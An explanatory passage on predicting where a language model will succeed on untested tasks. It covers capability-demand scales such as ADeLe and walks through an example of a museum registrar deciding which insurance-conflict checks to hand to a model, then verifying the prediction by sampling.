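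The method doesn't use human scores, but its scales draw on theories of human abilities, and their levels describe demands that human experts thought worth separating. A task can be difficult for a model for a reason no scale covers. Counting a short row of section signs would probably get low ratings for both reasoning and knowledge, so the program might predict success where one leading model failed. Researchers can add a scale once they know about such a weakness, and the program will learn from the results whether it matters.

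### Deciding about an untested task

Suppose a museum registrar wants to know which of 2,000 loan agreements conflict with a new insurance policy. No benchmark covers this task, so she asks a model to explain the most difficult clause in the policy, and it does so better than the museum's lawyer. If she judges the model as she would a person, she will trust it with the agreements, because a person who understood that clause could surely read a contract and notice a conflict. If she had first seen the model miscount the pages of an agreement, the same reasoning would have led her not to trust it with anything important.

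The general index can help her choose a model. If two models have similar scores, she might prefer the one that does better than its index implies on tests with long documents. She can't learn much from an item response model yet, because no language model has attempted her agreements. She could have several language models read agreements she has already checked and see which ones most of them get wrong, but this takes more work than testing one model.

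With ADeLe, the registrar would have a language model rate a sample of the agreements. Suppose the short ones require only moderate reasoning and legal knowledge, but the long ones, which have many amendments, also require a lot of attention and much more work. From the chosen model's record, the program predicts that it will judge 92% of the short agreements correctly and 60% of the long ones. She now has a reason to give it the 1,500 short agreements and keep the 500 long ones for her staff. She could not have learned this from the model's explanation of the clause, because explaining it didn't require the model to keep track of amendments.

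These figures are invented, and a real prediction could be wrong about documents so unlike those in a benchmark. So before relying on the prediction, she picks 50 short agreements at random, checks them herself and compares her answers with the model's. If the model gets all 50 right, its error rate on the short agreements is probably below 6%, since a model with a 6% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. Even then, the model could misjudge almost 90 of the 1,500. That may be acceptable if a mistake means an unnecessary phone call to a lender, but not if a painting travels uninsured.
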